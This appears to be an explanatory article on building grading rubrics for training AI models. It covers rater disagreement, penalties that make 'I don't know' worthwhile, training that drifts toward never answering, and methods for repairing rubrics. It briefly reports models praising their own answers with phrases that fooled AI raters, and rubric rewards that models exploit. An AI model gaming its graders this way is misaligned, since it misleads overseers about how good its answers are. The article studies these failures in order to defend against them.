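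People also scored answers differently on each criterion, and better weights can't remove that disagreement. In the clear cases, a person's own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness contradicted that person's preference in only 0.6% of comparisons. When the researchers substituted the average of three other people's scores, the figure rose to 28.8%.

A criterion can also leave out the knowledge needed to apply it. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic write rubrics and score AI answers. They told the writers to include every necessary fact in the criterion. For example, "Mentions the capital of Canada" isn't enough because it leaves out the answer, Ottawa.

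Five AI models then applied the rubrics. They had most trouble with criteria that required them to judge as a native speaker would, and four of the five were too lenient overall. Only one expert scored each answer, so some of the differences between the models' scores and the expert's may reflect that expert's opinion. Still, the advice is sound and applies well beyond culture. For example, a rater who doesn't know pharmacology can check whether an answer "warns that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys when taken with lisinopril and a diuretic", but not whether it "mentions any serious interaction".

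### Rewarding "I don't know"

If a score counts only right answers, a model loses nothing by guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of grading is one reason models state falsehoods confidently.

The usual remedy gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining to answer and −λ for a wrong one (λ here is the size of the penalty). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if:

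p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. OpenAI ranks no answer above a wrong one, and this rule puts numbers on that ranking. Someone still has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is, and a sensible penalty for a film's release date would be far too small for a drug dose.

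The rule is right for a model that can already estimate its chance of being correct, but it can fail in training. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a model that answers with probability s and otherwise declines. If answering earns A points on average, training changes the model's tendency to answer in proportion to s(1 − s)A. Early on, the model is often wrong, so A is negative and the model learns to decline. Once it answers only 1% of the time, the change is about 25 times smaller, for the same A, than when it answered half the time. Even if the model could now answer well, it would rarely answer, and training would correct this very slowly.

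The paper reports that models can drift towards answering nothing, and that the penalty for moving away from the original model fails to prevent this. A developer who penalises errors therefore needs to track how many questions the model answers as well as how many it gets wrong.

### Repairing the criteria

Missing criteria can be added during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which an AI model compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version, eight pairs at a time by default, and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. Models trained this way did up to 8% better than models trained on fixed rubrics.

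This method can catch habits that nobody foresaw. Earlier researchers had found models praising their own answers with phrases such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often fooled AI raters. But Rezaei and colleagues tell the AI model to base every new criterion on something in one of the two answers, not on its own knowledge. If neither answer mentions the kidneys, the method can't add a criterion about them.

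Zhang and colleagues concentrate on the best answers instead. For each prompt, an AI model takes the two highest-scoring answers from a pool written by strong models, works out what distinguishes them and refines the rubric. It then scores the pool again and repeats the process. They trained a small model on the original and refined rubrics and compared its answers with those of a stronger model:

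| Rubric used in training | Wins on health questions | Wins on finance questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Refined on four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 49.6% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, which may have helped. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, the score rose less, from 0.300 to 0.351.

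Other repairs change how criteria combine. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses an AI model to sort each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all the criteria in that group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, the small model scored 36.8 on the consensus criteria, compared with 26.0 under the ordinary sum, and covered slightly more of the individual criteria. The untrained model scored well above both, at 54.1, but partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics required.

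A stricter version gives no points to an answer that fails a mandatory criterion. *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) uses this rule to test whether models recognise the real problem in a professional task, such as a salary negotiation in which a rival offer may be invented. The best of the 16 models passed the mandatory criteria on only 27.9% of tasks. When models failed them, they still met about half of the other criteria, so simply adding up the points would have given them substantial credit for solving the wrong problem. In training, however, this rule could give every answer in a group a score of zero, and GRPO would then get no training signal from that prompt.

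Developers can also make a rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this by leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, but this can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair faulty criteria before training starts.

To find missing criteria, a developer could ask specialists to read the current model's highest-scoring answers. Zhang and colleagues' analysis suggests that an expert's time is most useful here, although they used an AI model for the comparisons. If all the top answers about ibuprofen leave out the kidney warning, comparing them won't reveal the omission. A pharmacist could notice it in the first answer she read and add a criterion for the warning before training continued.
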